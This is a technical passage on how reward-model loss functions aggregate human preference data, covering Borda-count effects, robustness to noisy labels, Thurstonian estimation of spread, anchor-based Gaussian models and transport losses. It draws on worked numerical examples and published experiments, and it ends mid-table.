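X beats both Y and Z with 60% of the votes, and Y beats Z with 90%. X also has the highest mean value, at 6, followed by Y at 2.8 and Z at 2. But Y wins an average of 65% of the votes against the other two, while X wins 60%, so cross-entropy puts Y first. The fitted scores are about 1.17 for Y, 1.03 for X and 0 for Z. With these scores, the model predicts that 46% of people prefer X to Y, although 60% do.

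The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can assign any scores, and pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the responses. In the example, Y scores highest if the three pairs are equally common, but X scores highest once comparisons between X and Y make up more than about 43% of the data. The developer's choice of which responses to compare can therefore decide which one scores highest, even if nobody's opinion changes. Real data seldom meet the uniform-sampling condition, since annotators often see only two responses to a prompt. If a model could score the responses to each prompt independently, the order of those two would follow the majority. In practice the model generalises across prompts, so the theorem is only a rough guide.

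Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result in a small simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued a response at its number. From 0.8 up, half the people valued a response at twice its number and the rest valued it at zero, so its mean value was still its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the mean. The Borda count ranks response 0.9 level with response 0.4, although response 0.9 has more than twice the mean value.

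Other losses combine the votes differently. Squared error on the margin gives scores that are a linear function of the Borda count. In the example with three responses, the sigmoid loss instead favours the order X, Y, Z, because widening the gaps in that order brings the loss on every pair towards its minimum. A developer who chooses a loss is in effect also choosing a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest separating the two choices by training a classifier to predict the vote share for any pair and then applying a rule to its predictions. The vote shares are enough to compute the Borda count and to apply Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by their majority wins minus their majority losses.

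The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as voting theorists have long known. In the example, the 60% who like X best can help it by claiming to prefer Z to Y, which lowers Y's average without hurting X. If slightly more than a tenth of all annotators do this (about one in six of those who favour X), the model ranks X first. Annotators need some idea of which other responses are in competition to use this tactic. A paid crowd worker has little reason to bother, but an organised group voting on a public website might. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the incentive from theory and do not test whether annotators act on it.

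### When the majority's gain is smaller than the minority's loss

Pairwise votes record which response a person prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of utility from response A, 40% lose 5, and response B is worth 0 to everyone. A wins the vote, and cross-entropy gives it a margin of 0.405 over B. But the mean utility of A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so people are on average worse off with A than with B. If the minority lost only 0.5, the mean would be +0.4, and if it lost 500, the mean would be −199.4. The votes would be the same in all three cases, so no loss function computed from the votes alone could distinguish them.

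Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of mean utilities from comparisons. In their proof, response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for a mean of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for a mean of −1. Both populations split their votes evenly, so any method must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

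The Borda count replaces the utility a person assigns to a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking of all the responses, then averages the percentiles across people. A disastrous response and a merely disappointing one can both get a low percentile, even if their utilities differ greatly. The Borda count still ranks responses in the same order as mean utility if people's departures from the mean are random, independent and identically distributed for every response. A response that harms a few people and is harmless to the rest violates this condition.

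If people could report their utilities directly, least-squares regression would recover the mean. For response A, it would minimise 0.6(u − 1)² + 0.4(u + 5)², giving u = −1.4. But the reported numbers would have to mean the same thing for everyone, and comparisons became popular partly because they don't require this.

Whether a model should follow the mean is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms students who depend on the money. Following the mean would be better in this case. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone who exaggerates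 her ratings can move the average a long way, whereas her vote counts the same as anyone else's.

### Losses that resist noisy labels

Everything so far treats each vote as a sincere judgement. If some votes are mistakes, a developer may want the model to ignore them, and this is the purpose of symmetric losses. Nishimori and colleagues assume that each person has a correct label, which the recorded data reverse with some probability below one half. Suppose first that this probability, ε, is the same for every vote. The reversals then shrink A's lead, 2p − 1, to (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1). Under a symmetric loss, the average for the pair becomes

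a constant + (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1) ℓ(m).

The noise multiplies the part of the expected loss that depends on the model by the same positive number for every pair, so a model with a lower expected loss than another on clean labels also has a lower one on noisy labels. Cross-entropy lacks this property. If 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels are reversed, A gets 74% of the recorded votes, and the margin that minimizes cross-entropy falls from 2.197 to 1.046.

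For a fully flexible model with unlimited data, the smaller margin does not change the ranking. Uniform noise moves all vote shares towards one half in the same proportion, so the order of the Borda counts stays the same. Symmetric losses have an advantage when data are limited or the model cannot fit every pair. Suppose the model gives A a margin of 5 and the data contain a mistaken vote for B. The cross-entropy loss on that vote is 5.01, and it grows with the margin. The sigmoid loss is 0.99 and never exceeds 1. Its slope there is also close to zero, so the mistake has almost no influence on the scores.

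Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to noise that reverses votes for the first response and votes for the second at different rates. They argue that the two rates average out because swapping the responses also swaps the label. This holds if the order of the responses is random, so a habit of choosing the first response cancels out. They also mention an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers regardless of quality. That bias does not cancel out, because it favours the same answer in either position. If 45% of people prefer GPT-4's answer and two fifths of the others vote for it out of habit, it receives 67% of the votes, and every loss in the table scores it above the other answer. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out noise that depends on the particular pair.

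A second theorem is that any classification-calibrated loss ranks responses correctly if, in every pair, most people prefer the response with the higher true reward. The example with X, Y and Z meets this condition if the true reward is the mean value, yet cross-entropy wrongly ranks Y above X. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, that one set of scores can reach the best margin for every pair at once.

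The researchers tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits. Each image's true reward was its digit, and they generated the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a 2 beat a 1 only 73% of the time even before they reversed any labels. They trained small image networks on 10,000 pairs and measured how often the networks gave the larger digit the higher score in 1,000 new pairs. The table shows this accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

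| Labels reversed | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| 20% | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| 30% | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 | 58.3 | 57.6 |

Accuracy falls much less with the ramp and sigmoid losses than with the logistic loss. In the ideal case, uniform noise should not change the logistic loss's ranking, so its decline probably reflects mistakes the networks memorised while going through the same 10,000 votes a hundred times. The unhinged loss is symmetric but does poorly on clean labels, so symmetry alone does not make a loss good. The test also measures only whether the order is right, and the sigmoid and ramp losses would do much worse at predicting how often a 2 beats a 1.

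In a second experiment, the researchers used the losses to train a language model, Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct, directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model. They took 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, and reversed up to 40% of them. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the trained model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. With 40% of the labels reversed, the model trained with the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of the time on Anthropic HH and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, against 79.6% and 55.5% for the model trained with the logistic loss. The gains support the theory for random reversals, but the experiment provides little evidence about real disagreement, because the researchers added the noise themselves and the original UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4's evaluations.

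A single round of votes in a real dataset does not show which minority votes are mistakes. A symmetric loss treats vote shares of 90% and 74% alike, whether the difference comes from noise or from real disagreement between people. No loss computed from the votes alone can both preserve the vote share and be unaffected by errors that change it.

A developer who knows the error rate can avoid this conflict. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, a recorded share of 74% implies a true share of (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), or 90%. One method in the language model experiment builds this correction into the logistic loss. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true error rate, but at 40% noise it won 79.7% on Anthropic HH and 55.2% on UltraFeedback, no better than the uncorrected loss. The correction is right on average, but it magnifies chance variation in the data. With real annotators, the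 developer would also have to estimate the error rate, for example by asking the same people to label the same pairs twice.

Which loss is better depends on how the developer will use the scores. To pick the higher-scoring of two responses, only the order matters, and a symmetric loss may give a more reliable order when many labels are careless. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct order is also enough for reinforcement learning to raise a language model's average true reward. But their theory assumes that the response the majority chooses has the higher true reward. In the example where 60% gain 1 and 40% lose 5, producing response A more often would count as an improvement. If the developer wants a warning that many people object, a symmetric loss is a poor choice, because it favours the same large margin whether the minority is 1% or 49%.

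### What annotators noticed

Votes also depend on what annotators pay attention to. Suppose response A in the headache example recommends a dangerous dose. One annotator in four checks the dose and votes for B. The others compare only style and detail, and 80% of them choose A. A then receives 60% of the votes, and cross-entropy gives it a margin of 0.405, the same as if 40% of people had different tastes from the rest, even though everyone might have chosen B after checking the dose.

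What each annotator noticed is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. Collecting more votes of the same kind would only measure the 60% more precisely. A symmetric loss would make the result worse, because it treats the votes of annotators who found the danger as noise and pushes the margin further towards A. Its guarantee holds only when fewer than half the labels are wrong, and here 60% are.

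## Whether comparisons alone reveal the spread of judgements

A Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement about a pair only by shrinking the margin. A model with two outputs for each response, one for average opinion and one for spread, could distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people admire and others reject. But the spread output is useful only if the training labels contain enough information to determine it.

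### The Gaussian model

The oldest model of this kind is Thurstone's. It assumes that the values people assign to a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. For each comparison, the model draws one value for A and one for B, independently, and the higher value wins. The difference between the two draws is also normal, with mean r_A − r_B and variance s_A² + s_B², so

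P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

Here Φ is the normal cumulative function, which gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

If the mean is 1 for A and 0 for B, and both standard deviations are 1, the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.707, and 76% of people prefer A. Means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2 give the same ratio and vote share, as do means of 11 and 10 with standard deviations of 1. The vote share also doesn't show which response divides people more. With means of 1 and 0, it is 76% whether the standard deviations are 1.4 for A and 0.2 for B or the reverse.

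### What the proof establishes

Fang and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every mean leaves this formula's preference probabilities unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or its unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the zero point is undetermined, because the fixed size of the random error sets the unit.

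Comparisons alone don't supply a zero point, which is an old difficulty. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Recovering the zero point takes further experiments or assumptions.

The proof leaves room for comparisons to carry information about relative spread. If A's standard deviation is three times B's, that ratio survives either change. The ranking of responses also stays the same, even if the developer penalises spread by scoring each response as r − ks, because multiplying by c and adding b turns this score into c(r − ks) + b. The ambiguity therefore does not affect a developer who only wants the best of sixteen responses, but it matters for absolute questions, such as whether a tenth of people would find a response unacceptable.

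The ambiguity is wider in ordinary preference data, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Each prompt could have its own shift and multiplier without changing any vote. Standard deviations are therefore not comparable across prompts, so a developer could not use them to find the most divisive answers in a dataset.

### Recovering relative spread

Comparing several responses with each other can narrow down their relative spread. Suppose A beats B with 76% of the votes and B beats C with 76%. If all three have the same spread, A should get 92% against C. If their means are 2, 1 and 0, and B has a variance of 1.5 while A and C have 0.5, A should get 98%. With the same means but a variance of 0.5 for B and 1.5 for A and C, A should get 88%. The third vote share can therefore show that the spreads differ, although other combinations of means and spreads would fit the same three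 shares.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone worked out how many items such a calculation needs. He took one item's mean as the zero point and its standard deviation as the unit, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns for n items. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 vote shares. Four items give six unknowns and six vote shares, so four is the minimum. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later developed a way to estimate each item's spread and a criterion for deciding whether the data require unequal spreads. *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (Burros and Gibson, 1954) removed the assumption that the spreads are roughly equal.

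Having enough equations does not guarantee a good estimate. If all the means are equal, every pair divides people evenly whatever the spreads are. Even when the means differ, large differences in spread may barely affect the votes. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, in which each specimen's spread is 1.5 times that of the one below it, and its mean is higher by the lower specimen's standard deviation. Both neighbouring pairs give a vote share of 71%, although the second gap is 1.5 times as wide as the first. Comparing the two extremes would give 84.5%, whereas equal spreads with the same neighbouring shares would give 86.6%. The typical sampling error in such a share is 16 points with five voters and falls to 2 points only with about 300.

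Studies designed to measure preferences can collect more vote shares than there are unknowns to estimate. In Cattelan's main example, about 300 students compared six universities in all 15 possible pairs, which gives 15 vote shares for 10 unknowns. A typical preference dataset has only one pair per prompt, with a few votes on it. Even after fixing a zero point and a unit, that leaves one vote share to determine two unknowns, the gap between the means and the ratio of the spreads.

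Comparisons from other prompts help only indirectly. Cattelan notes that researchers can combine two paired-comparison studies only if the studies share at least one item. Two prompts normally share no responses, but a neural network can still connect them through similar features. Because refusals occur in many pairs, for example, it might learn that they divide people. *ResponseRank* adds the condition that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. A fitted spread can also reflect something other than people's opinions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to comparisons but does not assume that the scale recovers annotation noise. It finds that variation in response length can affect the fitted scale even when preference strength is unchanged.

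### When one annotator judges both responses

The Gaussian formula above assumes that the value an annotator assigns to A is unrelated to the value she assigns to B. Thurstone's full law includes a correlation ρ between the two, which changes the denominator to √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B). He argued that the correlation could be positive, because a judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, or negative, because an unusually fine specimen may make the other look worse. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, a correlation of 0.9 raises the vote share from 76% to 99%, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 72%.

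By Thurstone's count, five items are enough to find the spreads if every pair has the same correlation, because they give ten vote shares for nine unknowns. He called the problem insoluble when each pair can have its own correlation, because each new vote share then adds another unknown.

Correlations between judgements can hide their spread. Suppose people's judgements of responses X, Y and Z are independent and each have a variance of 1. The difference between any two then has a variance of 2. If the variance of X rises to 3 and its covariance with Y and with Z becomes 1, the variance of X − Y is 3 + 1 − 2, which is again 2, and the same holds for X − Z. Every vote share stays the same although the variance of X has tripled. Having each annotator compare all three pairs would not reveal the change either, because the joint distribution of the differences is also unchanged.

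*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) states the general result that the covariances of the items are not unique, while the variances of the differences between items are identifiable. Tsai, in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, describes the non-uniqueness of the classical paired-comparison models as well known. Estimates of each response's spread therefore depend on an assumption about correlations that cannot be tested with the votes.

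### Camps and wavering annotators

The normal distribution is also an assumption. Thurstone thought it safe for a group of judges unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against parts of a specimen. A developer most needs a measure of spread when the crowd is divided like this. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations in which half the people favour response B and half are against it. The votes split evenly in both, so a Gaussian model gives A and B the same mean, although B's true mean is higher than A's in one population and lower in the other.

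Spread may also come from annotators who waver, and detecting this requires repeat judgements from the same people. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show how to measure the persistent part of disagreement by comparing how often two annotators disagree with how often one annotator contradicts herself. If 70% of judgements favour A and 30% favour B, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time. An annotator who judges the pair twice would never contradict herself if everyone had a fixed view, but would do so 42% of the time if everyone chose A with a probability of 0.7. The larger the gap between the two rates, the more of the disagreement is persistent. The repeat judgements must be independent, because annotators who remember their first answer would make opinion look more fixed than it is.

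Annotators who have no preference but must choose add another ambiguity, which Saravanan and colleagues resolve by letting them abstain. In their tests, which used only synthetic data, a rule based on anonymous votes alone performed near chance at deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the responses or ask for more information. The rule became reliable when it also used repeated judgements and abstentions.

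### Two questions about each response

Fang and colleagues propose to fix the zero point and the unit with anchors, which are labels for single responses. Each anchor records whether the response's value reaches a lower threshold t1 and whether it reaches a higher threshold t2. In a survey, the corresponding questions might be "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this good?"

Let a1 and a2 be the shares of people who place the response above the two thresholds. Under the Gaussian model,

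a1 = Φ((r − t1)/s) and a2 = Φ((r − t2)/s).

Applying the inverse of Φ to the shares gives z1 = (r − t1)/s and z2 = (r − t2)/s. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r, so

s = (t2 − t1)/(z1 − z2) and r = t1 + s z1.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84.1% of people place a response above the lower threshold and 15.9% place it above the higher one, z1 is 1 and z2 is −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69.1% and 30.9%, z1 is 0.5 and z2 is −0.5, so the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. One threshold would not be enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation, since a share of 84.1% above −1 also fits a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

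The solution depends on assuming a normal distribution, as the headache example shows. Suppose the lower threshold separates "harmful" from "harmless but unhelpful", and the higher one separates "harmless but unhelpful" from "helpful and harmless". For response A, 90% of judgements lie above the lower threshold and 80% above the higher one, giving a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 4.5. For response B, the shares are 100% and 70%, and a share of 100% has no finite solution. If 99% is used instead, B has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1.

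Response A has by far the higher mean, although a tenth of the annotators call it harmful. Selecting by the mean would therefore favour A, while selecting by the tenth percentile would favour B, which scores 0.2 there against A's −1. A normal distribution is symmetric, so fitting one with a long tail of bad verdicts implies an equally long tail of excellent ones that nobody reported.

### The joint loss and the simulation

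In the anchor-guided method, a language model has two linear output layers, one for r and one for s². The training loss has two parts:

loss = preference loss + λ × anchor loss.

The preference loss is cross-entropy between the vote share and the Gaussian probability. The anchor loss is cross-entropy over three classes: below both thresholds, between them and above both. The model gives these classes probabilities of 1 − a1, a1 − a2 and a2. In the language model experiments, λ was 0.1.

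Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates of the mean and spread converge on the true values as both datasets grow, at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller one. The proof assumes that people's values are Gaussian and that the anchors come from the same distribution as the votes. Under these assumptions, the anchors alone can determine both quantities, and the comparisons only add precision.

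The simulation met these assumptions by construction. The researchers represented prompts and responses as random vectors and used fixed formulas to set each response's true mean and standard deviation. They generated 10,000 training comparisons, with five votes each according to the main description and ten according to the implementation details. For each anchor, they drew a value from the response's true distribution and recorded its class. Over 20 runs, small networks trained with anchors predicted preferences better overall than Bradley–Terry and plain Gaussian networks, and recovered the true means and deviations better than the plain Gaussian ones. They still outperformed the plain Gaussian networks when up to 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

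The ambiguity in the proof cannot account for this advantage. The researchers measured recovery by correlation with the true values, which does not change if all the estimates shift or scale together. Prompt-specific shifts could lower the correlation, as could the comparisons' limited information about spread. Accuracy and cross-entropy on comparisons depend only on the preference probabilities, so these shifts and scalings cannot affect them. Any gain on these measures must come from the anchors' additional information or from easier training.

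### Results with language models

For the main experiments, Fang and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from HelpSteer3 and 40,000 from PersonalLLM. Ten existing preference models supplied the votes in PersonalLLM. Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded the most divided pairs, those whose votes split exactly evenly.

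None of these datasets included the two threshold answers, so the researchers derived them from the scores of three other models. These were Skywork-Reward-V2, a published preference model, and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The language models rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, and the researchers combined these ratings into a weighted average. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each model's scores.

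The baselines were a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares, another trained on majority labels, and a Gaussian model without anchors. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model picked the better response on RewardBench, a benchmark for preference models.

| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
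|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
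| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

The best anchored model beats the best baseline in every row, by anywhere from 0.4 to 8.4 points. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, anchors sometimes made the results worse. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 59.3% using Bradley–Terry with vote shares, but 58.2% using anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

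The researchers then used 3-billion-parameter preference models trained on MultiPref to select responses and for training. For best-of-n selection, a small Llama model generated 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and each preference model selected one from up to 64 of them. UltraRM-13B, another preference model, scored the selected responses, and those selected by the anchored models scored higher than those selected by any of the baselines. Selecting by a low percentile of the predicted distribution also gave higher scores than selecting by a high one, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that penalising uncertainty makes selection more reliable.

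Policy training used 20,000 prompts and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and UltraRM-13B again scored the results. Scores stayed high with the anchored models but soon fell with the plain Gaussian model and the majority-label Bradley–Terry model. These two had done about as well as the vote-share Bradley–Terry model in best-of-n selection. All these results measure agreement with another model's scores, so they do not show whether people would find fewer of the selected responses harmful.

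### Whose spread the model learns

The anchored models received labels that the baselines did not, often from sources that score much higher on RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 93.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 86.1%. Part of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model. A Bradley–Terry baseline trained with the same anchors would be needed to separate this effect from the benefit of predicting variance. Copying probably does not explain the whole gain, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 81.7%, and models trained with its anchors reached 83.8% on HelpSteer3 and 83.1% on MultiPref.

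It is more doubtful whether the predicted variance describes the crowd. The derivation needs the share of people above each threshold, but in the experiments one model gave each response a single score, and therefore one class. If that model scored each response at the crowd's mean, the two earlier responses with a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 would both fall between the thresholds. Their anchors would be identical, although 68% of people would place the first response there and only 38% the second.

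If the model can predict the judge's class from the text, the anchor loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation is close to zero, however much people disagree. If the class is hard to predict, a larger standard deviation lowers the loss. To this extent, the anchors train the model to estimate its own uncertainty about another model's score. The vote shares still provide information about people's judgements, but only through the comparisons, which have the limits described above.

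Fang and colleagues also report that the predicted mean and deviation were strongly correlated in the plain Gaussian model and less so with anchors. They conclude that anchors separate quality from uncertainty. But a weaker correlation does not show that the deviations are accurate, since people may disagree more about good responses than bad ones, or the reverse. In their tests on real data, they never compare the predicted deviation with the spread of annotators' ratings.

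HelpSteer2's individual ratings would allow such a test. For each response, a researcher could count how many annotators gave at least 2 out of 5 and how many gave at least 4, train on these answers as anchors, and check the predicted spread on responses held back from training. Differences in annotators' strictness would still be a problem, because they widen the spread of ratings for both responses without changing which one people prefer. If judgements of two responses have means of 1 and 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, 99% of people prefer the first. The joint loss treats the two judgements as independent, so with the same means it needs standard deviations of about 0.3 to fit that vote share, while the threshold answers imply 1.

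## What losses on response categories can recover

Comparisons provide little information about how much people's judgements of a single response differ, and Fang and colleagues' threshold questions measure this spread only if the judgements follow a normal distribution. Response categories record the differences directly, and a developer can train the preference model to predict the share of labels in each category. What the model learns then depends on how the loss compares the predicted shares with the observed ones.

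*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that cross-entropy is poorly suited to this task because it ignores how far apart the categories are, and proposes an optimal-transport loss instead.

### Six categories and the cost of confusing them

Li and colleagues combine three levels of helpfulness with two levels of harm and give each of the six combinations a reward.

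| Category | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| 2 | Neutral helpful, harmless | 0.5 |
| 3 | Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| 4 | Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| 5 | Neutral helpful, harmful | −1.5 |
| 6 | Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

"Neutral helpful" means the response contains the necessary information but adds little value. The model predicts a probability for each category. Reinforcement learning uses the mean reward as the score, which is the sum of each category's probability times its reward. A response that 90% of people put in category 1 and 10% in category 6 has a mean reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6.

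The transport loss is the smallest total penalty for moving predicted probability between categories until it matches the target. The penalty for each move is the share of probability moved times an entry in a table called the cost matrix. Li and colleagues set each entry to the absolute difference between the two categories' rewards. The penalty per unit of probability is therefore 0.5 for a move between categories 1 and 2, and 4 for a move between categories 1 and 6.

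With these costs, all the categories lie on one line, and the cheapest plan has a simple formula. The rewards in descending order are 1, 0.5, −1, −1.5 and −3, with gaps of 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 between them. For each gap k, let w_k be its width, P_k the predicted share of verdicts above it and Q_k the observed share. Then

transport loss = Σ w_k |P_k − Q_k|.

### How the two losses grade an error

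In an example from Li and colleagues, 90% of people put a response in category 1 and 10% in category 2. Two models correctly predict the 90%, but the first puts the remaining 10% in category 3 and the second puts it in category 6. Li and colleagues point out that cross-entropy is the same for both. As printed, however, both losses are infinite, because each model gives category 2 zero probability. If each model gives it a probability of 0.01 instead, the losses are finite and can be compared.

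| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted distribution | (0.9, 0.01, 0.09, 0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0.09) |
| Cross-entropy | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Transport loss | 0.135 | 0.315 |
| Predicted mean reward (true value 0.95) | 0.815 | 0.635 |

Cross-entropy is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.01 for both models. Nobody chose category 3 or 6, so their probabilities don't enter the sum. The transport loss is 0.09 × 1.5 for the first model and 0.09 × 3.5 for the second.

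In this example, the transport loss equals the error in the mean reward. In general, this error never exceeds the transport loss, which is an advantage if reinforcement learning uses only the mean. Cross-entropy gives a much weaker guarantee. Both models exceed the lowest possible cross-entropy by 0.230, and Pinsker's inequality then implies only that the mean reward is wrong by at most 1.36.

Li and colleagues generalise the example in a lemma. They state that if a model moves a small amount of probability from one category to one of two others, cross-entropy is the same whichever of the two receives it. This is true only if the target gives both receiving categories the same share, because adding ε to a category with a target share of q lowers the loss by q log(1 + ε/q), which increases with q. In the example both shares were zero, so the condition held.

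When the shares differ, cross-entropy can rank the two errors in the opposite order from the transport loss. Suppose 70% of people choose category 1 and 30% choose category 6, and a model predicts only 60% for category 1. If the model adds the missing 10 percentage points to category 6, cross-entropy is 0.632 and the transport loss is 0.4. If it adds them to category 2, cross-entropy is 0.719 and the transport loss is 0.05. The difference in cross-entropy depends on how many people chose the category that receives the extra probability, not on how bad that category is.

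### What cross-entropy recovers

Statisticians have studied such losses since the 1950s, at first to evaluate weather forecasts. A formula for paying forecasters should give them no reason to report anything except their real beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a formula proper if an honest forecast gives the best expected result, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse expected result. For a loss, this means its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution.

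Cross-entropy is strictly proper. As with pairwise votes, its expected value is the entropy of the crowd's judgements, which the model can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those judgements and the prediction, which is zero only if the two are the same. If 90% of the crowd put a response in category 1 and 10% put it in category 6, the best prediction is 90% and 10%. A developer can use that prediction to calculate the chance of a harmful verdict, the mean reward (0.6) and the variance of the reward (1.44).

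A loss that ignores the distance between categories can still recover the spread of the labels. The loss on a single annotator's label depends only on the probability the model gave to that label. If she chose category 1, the loss is the same however the model divides the remaining probability among the other categories. But other annotators choose other categories, and their labels determine where that probability should go. Distances matter only when the developer calculates something from the finished distribution.

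Gneiting and Raftery call losses of this kind local. They cite José Bernardo's proof that, under regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper local score. Bernardo favoured locality because he thought a scientist's conclusions should be judged by the probability she gave to the true value. Atmospheric scientists disagreed and developed scores that reward probability placed near the true value.

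The result extends to a model that makes a different prediction for each response. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives a theorem that a loss is strictly proper if and only if, for any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, its expected value is lowest exactly when the model predicts the correct distribution of outcomes for each input. For a preference model, the input is a prompt with a response, and the outcome is the category that a randomly drawn annotator would choose. Even one label per response can be enough to learn the distribution of outcomes if the training data contain many similar responses.

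Pooling annotators with different values is also less of a problem here than for a Bradley–Terry model, whose single score per response often cannot match the vote share in every pair. A model with six probabilities for each response can match every label distribution, whatever caused the disagreement. It does not learn who disagreed, or whether the people who found one response harmful also objected to another.

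Li and colleagues are therefore right about how cross-entropy penalizes errors, but their argument does not show that cross-entropy fails to represent spread or risk. With enough data and capacity, a model would make no errors. Real models do make errors, so how the loss penalizes them still matters.

### How transport loss can erase a minority

If the developer knows the true distribution for each response, the transport loss is also lowest when the model predicts that distribution. In practice she has a few labels per response. Suppose again that 90% of people would choose category 1 and 10% category 6, and that three randomly chosen annotators label each response. The table compares a model that correctly predicts a 10% share for category 6 with one that predicts 0%.

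| Annotators choosing category 6 | How often | Transport loss, predicting 10% | Transport loss, predicting 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 24.3% | 0.933 | 1.333 |
| 2 of 3 | 2.7% | 2.267 | 2.667 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 3.600 | 4.000 |
| Average | | 0.583 | 0.400 |

The false prediction has the lower average loss, so the transport loss on sampled labels is not proper. This happens because the average absolute distance to a set of numbers is lowest at their median, not their mean. The observed share for category 1 is 100% in most groups of three, so its median is 100%, and the model learns to predict 100%.

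*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) proves this for outcomes with two possible values. In its examples, when the true share is 60%, the model predicts 100% with one sample and 67% with six. When the true share is 90%, it predicts 100% with five samples. The paper also proves that, for any number of samples, the loss teaches a model to predict at least one uncertain outcome with certainty.

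The next table applies their result to different numbers of annotators. It gives the share for category 6 that minimizes the average transport loss when everyone else chooses category 1.

| Annotators per response | True share 10% | True share 20% | True share 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
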